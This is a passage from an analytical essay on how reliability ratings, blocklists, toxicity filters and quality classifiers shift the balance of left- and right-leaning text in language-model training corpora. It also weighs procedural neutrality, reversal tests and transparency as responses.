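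*Misinformation is a problem for political extremes, more so for conservatives* reports that the problem was greater among conservatives, but that liberals exposed to hardline liberal content also saw more misinformation. Quality therefore does not fall steadily from left to right.

### Filtering the example corpus by reliability

The example corpus has the same pattern. Its highly rated sources supply 24,000 of the 36,000 left-leaning documents and only 9,000 of the 24,000 right-leaning ones. A curator can use these ratings in several ways:

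| Rule | Left | Right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 36,000 | 24,000 | 1.5 |
| Count highly rated documents twice | 60,000 | 33,000 | 1.82 |
| Count highly rated documents four times | 108,000 | 51,000 | 2.12 |
| Keep only highly rated documents | 24,000 | 9,000 | 2.67 |
| Keep the best-rated half of each side | 18,000 | 12,000 | 1.5 |

Keeping only highly rated documents removes a third of the left-leaning text and 62.5% of the right-leaning text, even though the curator ignores politics. Repeating highly rated sources instead of deleting low-rated ones also shifts the balance toward left-leaning text, but by less.

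Keeping the best-rated half of each side preserves the original ratio of 1.5. But the right has only 9,000 highly rated documents, so the curator has to admit 3,000 poorly rated ones to reach 12,000, and has to drop 6,000 highly rated documents from the left. A left-wing columnist whose work was dropped could fairly complain that the curator had rejected accurate work and accepted less accurate work because of its politics.

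When reliability ratings correlate with political lean, any curator who filters by rating has to choose between applying the same standard of accuracy to every source, which makes the corpus more lopsided, and keeping the ratio between the two sides stable, which requires a lower standard for one of them.

The curator could partly solve this problem by keeping only the highly rated documents and counting each right-leaning one 1.78 times, which restores the ratio of 1.5. This repetition is well within the limit of four to seven uses that Ettinger and colleagues set, but it doesn't replace the variety lost with the excluded documents. If 8,000 of the 9,000 highly rated right-leaning documents came from business newspapers and dealt with the economy, only 1,000 of the original 8,000 on social questions would remain. The corpus would then represent the right mainly through its economic arguments.

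The ratio also depends on the cut-off. If 3,000 of the poorly rated right-leaning documents came from one large outlet just below the cut-off, as Fox News was on NewsGuard's scale, lowering the cut-off slightly would change the ratio from 2.67 to 2.0.

### Why right-leaning outlets score lower

If right-leaning outlets receive lower reliability ratings, it may be because they publish more falsehoods, because raters judge them more harshly, or because fact-checkers examine their claims more often. The curator's justification for filtering depends on the explanation. People on both sides could accept a preference for accuracy before knowing whom it would help, but neither would accept a preference for outlets just because its opponents like them.

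The main way to test professional raters for political slant is to compare their ratings with lay people's. Mosleh, Allen and Rand argue that slant is unlikely to explain the correlation because politically balanced groups of lay people rate outlets much as the professionals do. They cite Pennycook and Rand's 2019 study, which found an extremely high correlation between the two groups' ratings.

This is good evidence, but one weakness is the mix of websites. The 60 sites were 20 mainstream outlets, 22 hyperpartisan ones and 18 that published fake news. Almost anyone can tell National Public Radio from a fake news site, so a high correlation across all 60 is weak evidence about the harder cases in the middle.

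A balanced panel can also reproduce one party's ranking. Suppose Democrats rate three outlets at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, while Republicans have the opposite but weaker preference and rate them at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The averages are 0.65, 0.5 and 0.35, which is the Democrats' order. A Republican-only panel is therefore a stronger test of whether the ranking reflects only Democrats' views.

*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examines 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Twitter was 4.4 times as likely to suspend Trump supporters as Biden supporters, according to Slashdot's summary, *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*. But the Trump supporters had also shared many more links to untrustworthy sites, whether the researchers used ratings from a balanced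 group or from Republicans alone. Similar patterns appeared in data from 16 countries, so a peculiarity of American fact-checkers is a less likely explanation.

The study shows that a politically blind rule can affect the two sides very differently, as the accuracy filter does in the example corpus, but not that Twitter's rules were blind. MIT Sloan (2024) correctly says that the unequal suspensions are not evidence of biased policy, because either a biased or an unbiased policy could have produced them.

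The fact-checkers' own ratings are also evidence against a simple slant to the left, since they trusted Common Dreams and Raw Story less than Breitbart. Ad Fontes, whose analysts come from both the left and the right, rates Fox News and Common Dreams almost equally, and does the same for Breitbart and Raw Story. But Lasser's list puts Breitbart well below Raw Story. The ranking of comparable partisan outlets can thus depend on the rater, even though all the raters put the *New York Times* above all four.

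The choice of which claims to check is harder to rule out as a source of bias. Suppose two outlets each publish 1,000 claims, and each outlet gets 20 wrong. If fact-checkers examine 100 random claims from the first and 300 from the second, they will find about two falsehoods in the first and six in the second. A rater who counts failed fact-checks will rate the second outlet worse, although both are equally accurate. Using lay raters doesn't solve this problem, because they may have heard about an outlet's failures from the same fact-checks.

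X users can write corrections to posts, called Community Notes, which X displays only if raters who usually disagree with each other find them helpful. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) found a partisan difference by this measure as well. No panel of experts decides what counts as misleading, which answers an objection that the libertarian magazine Reason raised to the Twitter study. But users still choose which posts to write notes about.

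A more direct test would have people from both parties check every factual claim in random articles from each outlet, with the outlet's name hidden. It would help if other researchers ran it, because Rand co-wrote every study here that uses lay raters or Community Notes, as well as the comparison of rating sets. Given the existing evidence, slanted raters are unlikely to explain the whole gap, and a real difference in accuracy probably explains a good part of it. Nobody has shown how much of the gap comes from the selection of claims.

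### Wikipedia's list of sources

Wikipedia's editors keep a public list, known as "perennial sources", that rates the reliability of sources they have often argued about. They discuss each source and rate it as generally reliable, generally unreliable or somewhere in between. They can also deprecate a source, which means that editors should normally not cite it. Many training corpora include Wikipedia, so the sources its editors accept influence the text models are trained on, even if a curator never uses the ratings directly.

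Conservatives have attacked the list as a blacklist. Olohan (2025), in *Wikipedia Co-Founder Jimmy Wales Defends Blacklist Previously Exposed by MRC*, accused Wales of playing down the list's effect on right-leaning outlets while admitting that Wikipedia relies on legacy media. In October 2026 the Gateway Pundit published its own count in *Wikipedia Prohibits Content From 97% of Conservative News Websites* (Hoft, 2026), reporting that editors allowed 37 of 75 left-leaning sources (49%) but only 2 of 75 right-leaning ones (3%).

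Both critics have a stake, because Hoft lists the Gateway Pundit and the Media Research Center, which publishes Olohan's articles, among the outlets whose content Wikipedia editors are likely to remove. The count also depends on which 75 outlets Hoft chose for each side. A list of large left-leaning newspapers and small right-leaning websites would produce a big difference under any reliability rule. But a gap of 49% to 3% is too large to dismiss without a better count. A fair count would match outlets by size and type, then compare Wikipedia's ratings with those of balanced panels.

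In 2026, Larry Sanger tried to start a "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity" to change how Wikipedia represents different viewpoints, parties and religions. News Radio 690 KTSM's *Wikipedia Blocks Co-Founder Larry Sanger After Bias Reform Campaign* (2026) reports that Wikipedia blocked him in June, while the House Oversight Committee and other lawmakers were investigating alleged bias on the site. Britta Gustafson, a long-time editor who defends the ban in one of Techdirt's *wikimedia foundation* stories, says that the draft project broke no rule, but that Sanger recruited followers from outside, against rules meant to keep discussions fair. Gustafson adds that the existing rules already allow balanced articles, though writing them takes a great deal of research and patience.

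A curator who copied Wikipedia's list would inherit this argument. But the editors' discussions are at least public, so outsiders can see why a source was rejected, which a proprietary database doesn't allow.

### The Federal Trade Commission and NewsGuard

The US government has challenged reliability ratings more directly. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered NewsGuard to hand over records going back to 2018 on its ratings, methods and customers. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had already accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts "to censor the speech of conservative and independent media".

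Ferguson writes in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the FTC was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had colluded to withhold advertising from certain publishers by using shared lists. He cites the outstanding demands to 17 organisations, including NewsGuard, as evidence that the FTC was not punishing NewsGuard for its opinions. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low scores.

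The FTC also restricted NewsGuard's customers. In September 2025, it approved the merger of two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, on a condition that effectively prohibited Omnicom from using NewsGuard. *A First Amendment Win*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says that the first draft of the terms had no such condition and that Newsmax, which has a low NewsGuard score, had filed a 14-page comment asking for the terms to cover NewsGuard.

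NewsGuard sued in February 2026, alleging violations of its rights to free speech and against unreasonable searches. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the FTC settled in April with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, and then dropped its demand for records because the settlement had made them unnecessary. The settlement bars the groups from steering money according to an outlet's "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless an advertiser explicitly asks them to. NewsGuard said these terms made its position worse. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to temporarily block the FTC's measures, finding that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer in October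 about what harm it had suffered.

Friedrich's decision was based on harm, so it did not settle whether NewsGuard's ratings are slanted. The settlements also do not bind companies that build language models. A developer who decides alone to weight text by NewsGuard's scores is in a different position from competitors who agree to boycott a publisher. But the settlement's wording treats journalistic standards as something close to a political viewpoint, even though the 2025 US order on AI requires truth-seeking from models. A developer who sells to the government might reasonably hesitate to rely on a rating that a government agency has treated this way.

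### Using outlet ratings in a training corpus

Little is publicly known about whether developers use such ratings to build their corpora. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* lists "artificial intelligence providers" among the users of its scores, which cover more than 35,000 sources. These companies may use the scores to choose training text, or to decide which websites a finished model should cite when it searches for news. Olmo 3's quality classifier scores a page only on how it is written, not on the publisher's record of accuracy.

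Outlet ratings cover little beyond news. Lin and colleagues excluded BlogSpot, WordPress and Medium from their analysis because these are not news sites. A curator who uses the ratings therefore has to choose a default rating for blogs and other unrated sites. Treating them as unreliable would remove most independent writers, but the opposite default would let in unreliable sites that raters missed. When Lin and colleagues turned the Iffy index into a score, for example, they gave every unlisted site a 1, including one that the eight fact-checkers had rated at 0.

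Defaults can favour institutions too. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, which merges several lists, gives the maximum score to all 892 university websites it takes from a world ranking. A peer-reviewed article and a student society's manifesto on the same site would get the same score.

Bhadani, Flammini and colleagues (2020) suggest estimating an outlet's reliability from the political diversity of its audience, so that nobody has to judge its accuracy. An outlet with readers on both sides would rank above one with readers on only one. Because they tested the idea against expert ratings, their results can't show whether those ratings are slanted. The method would also penalise an accurate magazine for a small religious or political group, whose readers naturally resemble one another.

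A rating for a whole outlet can also be wrong for individual documents. Poorly rated sites often republish reports from agencies such as the Associated Press. If a builder removes duplicates by keeping only the most recently crawled copy of a report, and that copy is on a poorly rated site, a reliability filter applied afterwards will delete the report from the corpus. Applying the filter before removing duplicates avoids this.

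Opinion writing is harder to weight, because an outlet's record on facts is a weak reason to discard its arguments about values. A curator could apply the ratings only to news reports and leave opinion columns alone, which would keep more of the right-leaning documents in the example corpus. But columns that mix arguments about values with false claims would also stay in, as they can under viewpoint balance.

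## How blocklists and toxicity filters shift political content

Most filters that corpus builders use assess individual pages by their words, their tone or their resemblance to approved text, unlike reliability ratings, which apply to publishers. Builders adopt these filters to remove pornography, abuse and junk, but the filters can also change the ratio of left-wing to right-wing text in a corpus if one side uses more of the banned words, writes more about sensitive subjects, or sounds less like the approved text.

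### How the filters decide

A word blocklist is the simplest kind of filter. The builders of the C4 web corpus dropped every page that contained any term on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list's creators wanted to keep these terms out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

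A site blocklist applies the same idea to web addresses. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes one called UT1, which schools commonly use to control internet access. People and automated programs add to it several times a week, and its adult section has about 3.7 million entries. An entry can cover a single page or a whole domain.

Toxicity classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. They usually estimate the probability that a text is toxic, and the corpus builder removes texts that score above a threshold such as 0.8. A classifier can take context into account, but it also learns its annotators' ideas of what is offensive. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites research on Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. Perspective's scores matched the attitudes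 of conservative white women, who tended to rate African American dialect as more toxic.

A quality classifier scores text by its resemblance to approved text, not by whether it is harmful. For GPT-3, the approved text was Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit.

### How a filter can favour one side

A word list filters out text that contains a listed word, whether the text uses the word or quotes it. A civil-rights group's report that quotes racist threats could be removed, and so could a conservative parents' complaint that quotes a sexual passage from a school library book. An essay that argues politely for racial inferiority could be kept because, as Dodge and colleagues point out, text can be hateful without containing a listed word.

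Words tied to a group or a cause pose a different problem because both sides may use them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for words that appeared together unusually often on hyperpartisan sites in FineWeb. "Transgender" tended to appear with "people", "LGBTQ" and "rights" on left-leaning sites, and with "children", "women" and "school" on right-leaning ones. A filter that treated the subject as sensitive would remove text from both sides, and its effect on the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text would depend on which side wrote more about the subject.

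Site blocklists can remove a lot of harmless text along with the harmful text. Suppose one right-wing forum supplies 2,000 documents in the example corpus, and 100 of them contain slurs. A word list would remove those 100 and leave the left-to-right ratio at about 1.5. Blocking the forum's domain would remove all 2,000, including threads about taxes and farming, and raise the ratio to 1.64.

UT1 also has a separate list of blogs, which a curator might use to remove casual writing. If blogs are more common among right-leaning documents, as they are in the Olmo 2 data, this would remove a larger share of right-leaning text than of left-leaning text.

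### What the C4 blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues published C4 both with and without its word blocklist applied, so anyone can compare the two. The version without the blocklist has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, and the final version has 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. The list removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, because the removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. Longer pages have more chances to contain a banned word, so the list is more likely to remove a court judgment than a short comment.

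The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters covered medicine, religion, infant care, or law and politics.

They then estimated each document's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These differences are very large, but they involve few documents. The published shares work out to about 340,000 removed documents in the two minority dialects, around 1% of everything the list removed. Even before the blocklist, only about one document in 900 counted as African American English. With a category that rare, a small error rate in a model built for tweets could mean that much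 of the category is mislabelled pages.

Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned race or ethnicity. When the researchers read a sample of the removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these discussed same-sex relationships, including marriage.

The study did not measure political leaning, so it does not show that the blocklist pushed C4 to the right. People on both the left and the right write about same-sex marriage, and a sermon against pornography can contain the same banned words as an advert for it. Text in a minority dialect may have nothing to do with politics. *From Data to Model in Bias* audited C4 and found that it still leaned clearly left on LGBTQ rights, but the audit does not show how far it leaned before the filter.

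### What quality classifiers prefer

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They did not train any model on the articles. School newspapers suit this test because researchers can match each one to the wealth, education and politics of its area.

Among 10,000 opinion pieces, the filter scored those entirely about Trump and the presidential election 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by about 5. The filter therefore seems to favour political writing over most other student writing, especially when it has the detached style of a newspaper. Personal testimony, which is common in campaigns of every kind, would score lower.

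Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, even when the researchers controlled for the other factors. The individual effects were modest. A 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees went with a 1-point rise in the average score, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

*AboutMe* shows how much the choice of approved text affects which websites a filter keeps. The paper kept only the 10% of pages that each filter scored highest, and compared how many pages survived from different kinds of website. The three classifiers whose approved text included pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia kept 27% to 32% of pages from news and media sites, about three times the average. Another filter, which scored each page by how well a small language model trained on Wikipedia could predict it, kept 19% of pages from sites about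 God and church, nearly twice the average. Quality filters therefore don't necessarily penalise religious writing.

Approved text can also have a political slant. GPT-3's Reddit-based collection is not public, so Gururangan and colleagues examined an open copy. Its largest sources were the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*, though the *Daily Mail* also made the top ten. In 2016, 43% of Reddit's users called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. But the classifier uses only the words on a page, so it may rate professional news prose more highly whatever its politics.

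The filter did not favor accurate news. The researchers scored 9,900 articles from outlets rated high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and found no significant difference. One article from a low-rated site, which claimed that Germany was starving unvaccinated people to death, scored 0.93 out of 1. Since poorly rated American outlets tend to lean right, a filter that favored accuracy would probably have removed more right-leaning text than this one did.

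### Filters on recent web text

All the filter tests above used text from 2023 or earlier. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) tested seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English documents from Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl. They matched the people named in the documents to a database of 10.8 million people and counted how many mentions each filter would remove. They grouped the people by gender and as "Western" or "post-colonial", a category that includes African Americans.

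| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| fastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality, modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
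| Quality, modelled on Reddit links | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers mostly removed more mentions of women than of men, while the quality classifiers removed more mentions of men. The quality classifiers also removed far more text, so they probably influence a corpus more than the filters people usually argue about. C4's list had a smaller effect in this study than in C4 itself, partly because the researchers applied it to sentences instead of whole documents.

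Some of the difference between women and men comes from subject matter. Among Western women, the filters for harmful text removed more mentions of pornographic actors than of any other occupation. Politicians were the second most common occupation among the post-colonial women in the samples, but not one of the five occupations that these filters removed most often.

The filters also flagged different kinds of text as harmful. The most frequent matches for C4's list were words about sex and pornography, while those for the HateBase list included "slave", "blacks" and "married to", so the HateBase list could remove sentences from a history of abolition or a wedding announcement. A quality filter can't replace a toxicity filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that the Reddit-based classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful, so it increased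 the share of toxic text.

It is hard to know which of these filters developers use for current models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that newer ones tend to disclose less. The reports for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 described no filter for harmful pretraining text. In its report for Gemma, Google said only that it had used heuristics and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content.

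### Evidence on left and right

None of these experiments labelled documents as left-leaning or right-leaning before and after a filter. The nearest result is in an appendix to the school newspaper study. When Gururangan and colleagues added each county's 2016 Republican vote share to their model, newspapers in more Republican counties scored lower, with a difference of about 4.6 points between a county that voted 30% Republican and one that voted 70% Republican.

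Once vote share was added to the model, the effects of rural location and house prices were no longer significant. The three are so closely related that the data can't separate their effects well. The researchers thought wealth and geography were a more plausible explanation than parents' politics, and left vote share out of their main model. Vote share also describes the place rather than the article, and a student in a Republican county may be a Democrat or may be writing about a football match. The result is a reason to test whether quality filters remove more conservative text, but it doesn't show that they do.

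A comparison between corpora gives weak evidence against the idea that heavier filtering generally removes more right-leaning text. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated of their four pretraining sets, had the highest left-to-right ratios, at 2.55 and 2.27. The more heavily curated Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 had ratios of 1.77 and 1.66. Opposition to free-market policies was also about twice as strong in the two less curated sets. However, the four sets also differ in age and sources, and much of Dolmino 3 is synthetic, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any filter.

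### Comparing the corpus before and after each filter

An auditor can measure a filter's effect directly by labelling the political leaning of the documents it keeps and removes. Suppose a filter removes 10% of the left-leaning documents in the example corpus and 5% of the right-leaning ones. It keeps 90% of the first group and 95% of the second, so the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents falls from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.90 / 0.95 = 1.42.

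That looks like a mild bias against the left, but it needn't be. Suppose the filter removes 15% of the documents on social questions from each side, because they mention sex or violence more often, and nothing on the economy:

| Example corpus (invented figures) | Left | Right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, before and after | 12,000 | 16,000 | 0.75 |
| Social questions, before | 24,000 | 8,000 | 3.0 |
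| Social questions, after | 20,400 | 6,800 | 3.0 |
| All documents, before | 36,000 | 24,000 | 1.5 |
| All documents, after | 32,400 | 22,800 | 1.42 |
| Removed documents | 3,600 | 1,200 | 3.0 |

Within each subject, the filter removes the same share of left-leaning and right-leaning text, so neither subject's ratio changes. The overall ratio falls from 1.50 to 1.42 because the filter removes more text on the subject where left-leaning text is more common. An auditor who reported only the overall fall would wrongly suggest that the filter treated left-leaning and right-leaning documents on the same subject differently. This doesn't settle whether such a shift counts against a curator who has followed neutral rules.

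A useful test therefore needs more than two totals:

1. Save every document that a filter removes, and record which filter removed it.
2. Draw random samples of the removed documents and the kept ones, and label both by lean and by issue.
3. For each issue, calculate what share of each side's documents the filter removed.
4. Run each filter alone as well as in its usual place in the sequence.

Sampling the removed documents saves a lot of work. Comparing separate samples of the corpus before and after filtering would take about 11,000 slanted documents in each sample to detect a change in the ratio from 1.50 to 1.42. The ratio among the removed documents is 3.0, so 200 slanted ones would give a 95% interval of roughly 2.2 to 4.1, well above 1.5. People could label that many by hand, which would avoid relying on a classifier whose error rates may be different for text full of slurs or sexual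 words.

Running each filter alone matters because different filters often flag the same sentences. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment, profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged. If Perspective ran after profanity-check, it would seem to have almost no effect, and an auditor might conclude that it has no slant. But profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged, so the order of those two would matter less.

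The auditor should also count tokens, since the share of tokens that C4's blocklist removed was nearly three times the share of documents. Even a thorough comparison misses sites that refuse crawlers, because their pages never reach the builder. The political effect of those refusals depends on how the auditor measures lean. Among rated news outlets, left-leaning ones blocked OpenAI's crawler far more often than right-leaning ones. But when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti classified 15,200 websites of all kinds by whether Democrats or Republicans shared their links, the blocking rates were almost equal, at 7.3% for hyperpartisan left sites and 7.0% for hyperpartisan right ones.

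Outsiders can run the full test only if the builder releases the removed text or enough detail to recreate the filter. C4 meets this condition, so someone could label samples from the versions with and without its blocklist and measure how the blocklist affected left-leaning and right-leaning text. If a model's report doesn't describe its filters, only the company that built the model can run the test.

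## Neutral rules instead of balanced results

Defenders of procedural neutrality hold that a corpus is neutral if the rules that produced it were neutral, whatever its left-to-right ratio. In the example corpus, a filter for sexual or violent text lowered that ratio from 1.5 to 1.42 while treating both sides alike on every subject. They would say the curator has nothing to correct.

### Five conditions for a neutral rule

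A curator's rules are procedurally neutral if they meet five conditions:

1. Each rule has a non-political reason, such as removing spam.
2. The curator fixes the rule before learning its effect on left-leaning and right-leaning text.
3. The rule applies in the same way to every document.
4. The curator publishes the rule and the reason for it.
5. People whose text the rule removes can contest the decision.

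Suppose a blocklist wrongly classes a farming forum as pornographic. Under the fifth condition, the owner can ask for a review, and the curator then has to decide whether the forum is pornographic. Restoring it because the corpus needs more writing by rural conservatives would break the first condition.

None of the conditions involves a ratio, so the example corpus passes at 1.42. It would also pass at 2.67, the ratio after a curator keeps only highly rated sources, provided the curator chose the ratings for accuracy and didn't know their political effect. In Rawls's terms, the conditions concern procedure and aim, not effect.

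For a quality classifier, the first condition must also cover the choice of approved text. A curator who uses Wikipedia as the model of good writing should tell readers why they chose it.

### What can be said for ignoring the ratio

Procedural neutrality doesn't require a political axis or a midpoint, so it avoids most of the disputes about measurement. An auditor can check when the curator set a rule, rerun it on a random sample of the crawl, and compare the results with the log. If the rule discards pages under 50 words but the log lists 30-word pages from one newspaper as kept, the auditor can tell that the curator broke the rule without deciding whether the newspaper is left-wing.

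American disputes over electoral districts offer a parallel, because the party that draws the map can often give itself extra seats. In *Vieth v. Jubelirer* (2004), Justice Anthony Kennedy observed that no definition of fair districts was generally accepted. People who can't agree on a fair result may still agree on rules, such as keeping districts compact. In *Principles and Politics*, Kenny found that the maps drawn after the 2020 census complied most with the nonpartisan rules whose violations were easiest to measure. In a training corpus, that favours length limits over rules such as "remove low-quality text", which a curator can bend without anyone noticing.

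### Three objections

Neutral rules preserve any slant in the documents the curator collected. A rule that removes a tenth of the documents on each side leaves the ratio at 1.5, regardless of what caused the imbalance. A curator can also apply the five conditions to the crawler, but doing so can't change who writes for the web.

A curator can also choose among politically blind rules while knowing how each one shifts the political balance. Suppose the curator needs five filters, and each has two equally defensible settings, one that multiplies the left-to-right ratio by 1.05 and one that divides it by 1.05. Always choosing the first setting raises the example corpus's ratio from 1.5 to 1.91, while always choosing the second lowers it to 1.18.

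The second condition is meant to prevent this, but it becomes harder to meet as researchers publish more. There is a good non-political reason to obey robots.txt, which is to respect site owners' wishes. But a curator who has read Bouchaud and Ramaciotti knows that left-leaning news outlets block OpenAI's crawler far more often than right-leaning ones do. If that knowledge disqualified the rule, few rules would remain. A more realistic condition would let the curator know a rule's political effect but not act on it. The test would then depend on the curator's intentions, which outsiders can never fully discern, as Fisher and colleagues point out. Where several settings serve the purpose equally well, the curator could avoid suspicion by publicly choosing one at random.

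According to the leading opinion in the US Supreme Court case *Davis v. Bandemer* (1986), excerpted by Oxford University Press, it should not be very hard to prove that legislators intended the likely political consequences of their map. Curators usually know much less about the politics of a web page than legislators know about a district, so the same inference about their intent is weaker. The opinion also required proof of an actual discriminatory effect and denied that the Constitution requires seats in proportion to votes. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the Court ruled that federal courts can't decide partisan gerrymandering claims.

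The remaining objection is that if an audit shows a filter removes 62.5% of the right-leaning documents and a third of the left-leaning ones, keeping the filter is a decision about a known effect. Defenders can answer that keeping a rule for its original reason differs from keeping it for its effect, and that changing it just to improve the ratio would make the ratio the target again. This answer is fair when the filter does its job well, but poor when the curator never checked what the filter removed, since labelling a few hundred removed documents takes little work.

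### Reversing the partisan effect

One fix is to ask whether the curator would keep the rule if its effects on the two sides were swapped. The idea comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's "turnabout thought experiment," which *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* (Duarte et al., 2015) recommends to reviewers of research on politically charged topics. Reviewers ask themselves how they would react if someone used the same standards of evidence to argue for the opposite ideological conclusion. A curator would imagine that the accuracy filter removed 62.5% of the left's documents and a third of the right's.

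The reversal test needs only two sides and a measured effect, and it allows any ratio that the curator would accept in either direction. Its weakness is that people may not answer honestly or may not know what they would accept. *Citizen Assessment of Electoral Reforms* reports two panel studies in which Americans rated proposed election rules for fairness and later learned whether the rules would help their party. Supporters of both parties became more favourable to rules they had rated unfair if those rules seemed to help their side. McCarthy (2019), in *The Limits of Partisanship in Citizen Preferences on Redistricting*, is more optimistic and argues that most citizens prefer fair rules to party advantage when the choice is explicit, though a minority of committed partisans do not.

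An experiment would be more reliable than introspection. A curator could describe the same filter to two groups of 100 reviewers, telling one group which party it actually favours and telling the other that it favours the opposing party. If 70% of the first group approved and only 50% of the second did, the gap would be well outside sampling error, and party advantage would be influencing the reviewers' judgement.

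An honest answer to the reversal test does not settle disagreement over the rule itself. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts distinguish "party promotion", a wish to leave up falsehoods that help one's own side, from a "preference gap", a difference over whether falsehoods should be removed at all. In their experiment, Democrats were about twice as likely as Republicans to want false headlines removed, even when both agreed that the headlines were false. A Democratic curator might therefore delete falsehoods from both sides equally and easily pass the reversal test, but a Republican could still object that deletion was the policy Democrats already preferred.

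### Looking for a less one-sided rule

Another possible repair is to borrow the disparate-impact test from US employment law. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an employer can lose a discrimination case over a rule that applies to everyone, even without intending to discriminate. The worker must first show that the rule excludes one protected group, such as a race or sex, much more than another. The employer must then show that the job requires the rule. The worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory rule that would serve the employer's purpose as well but that the employer refuses to adopt. Political opinion is not a protected characteristic under that law, so the test is only a model for curating a corpus.

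It works well on the right-wing forum with slurs in 100 of its 2,000 documents. Either blocking the domain or removing only those 100 documents gets rid of every slur, but blocking the domain raises the corpus's ratio to 1.64, while removing the documents barely changes it. The curator therefore has no good reason to block the domain.

The obvious alternative to the accuracy filter is to keep all sources but count the highly rated ones twice. This lowers the ratio from 2.67 to 1.82, but poorly rated sources would then supply 29% of the weighted documents instead of none. The alternative therefore doesn't serve the purpose equally well, and the curator may keep the filter. The repair is most useful when two rules do serve the purpose equally well, because if an alternative were almost as accurate and much less one-sided, the curator would have to make a political judgement about how much accuracy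 to give up for balance.

US regulators also use a rough test that treats a rule as suspect if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of another's. The accuracy filter keeps 37.5% of right-leaning documents and 66.7% of left-leaning ones, a ratio of about 0.56, so it is suspect. The domain block keeps 91.7% and 100%, a ratio of about 0.92, so it passes, even though a clearly better rule is available. A curator should therefore look for alternatives whether or not a filter passes the test.

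Measuring which rule is less one-sided still requires an axis and a midpoint. These matter less here than in viewpoint balance, since one rule may turn out less one-sided than the other on every axis anyone proposes. The curator should also compare removal rates, not final ratios. A filter that deleted a third of the left-leaning documents and none of the right-leaning ones would bring the example corpus to a ratio of exactly 1.0 while treating the two sides unequally.

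### What a curator would have to publish

If people can't agree on the rules either, a curator can publish what went into the corpus and let them judge. Ceron and colleagues prefer this to any target, because documentation lets people trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. For a political audit, a curator would publish the sources and the amount of text from each, the filters, samples of what each filter removed, the mixing weights, and the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text on several axes.

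Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, cover part of this. They are standard questionnaires about why someone made a dataset, what it contains, how its makers collected and cleaned it, and whether they saved the raw version. They include a question about whether the data reveals people's political opinions, but it concerns privacy.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, distinguish descriptions of data from access to it. Access can mean checking whether a given document is in the corpus, receiving a sample, or receiving everything. They argue that judging how representative a corpus is requires a large enough random sample or the whole corpus. Measuring a left-to-right ratio requires the same. The sample needn't be huge. If 6% of documents are slanted and the ratio is 1.8, a random sample of 10,000 documents would give a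 95% interval of about 1.5 to 2.1, ignoring labelling errors.

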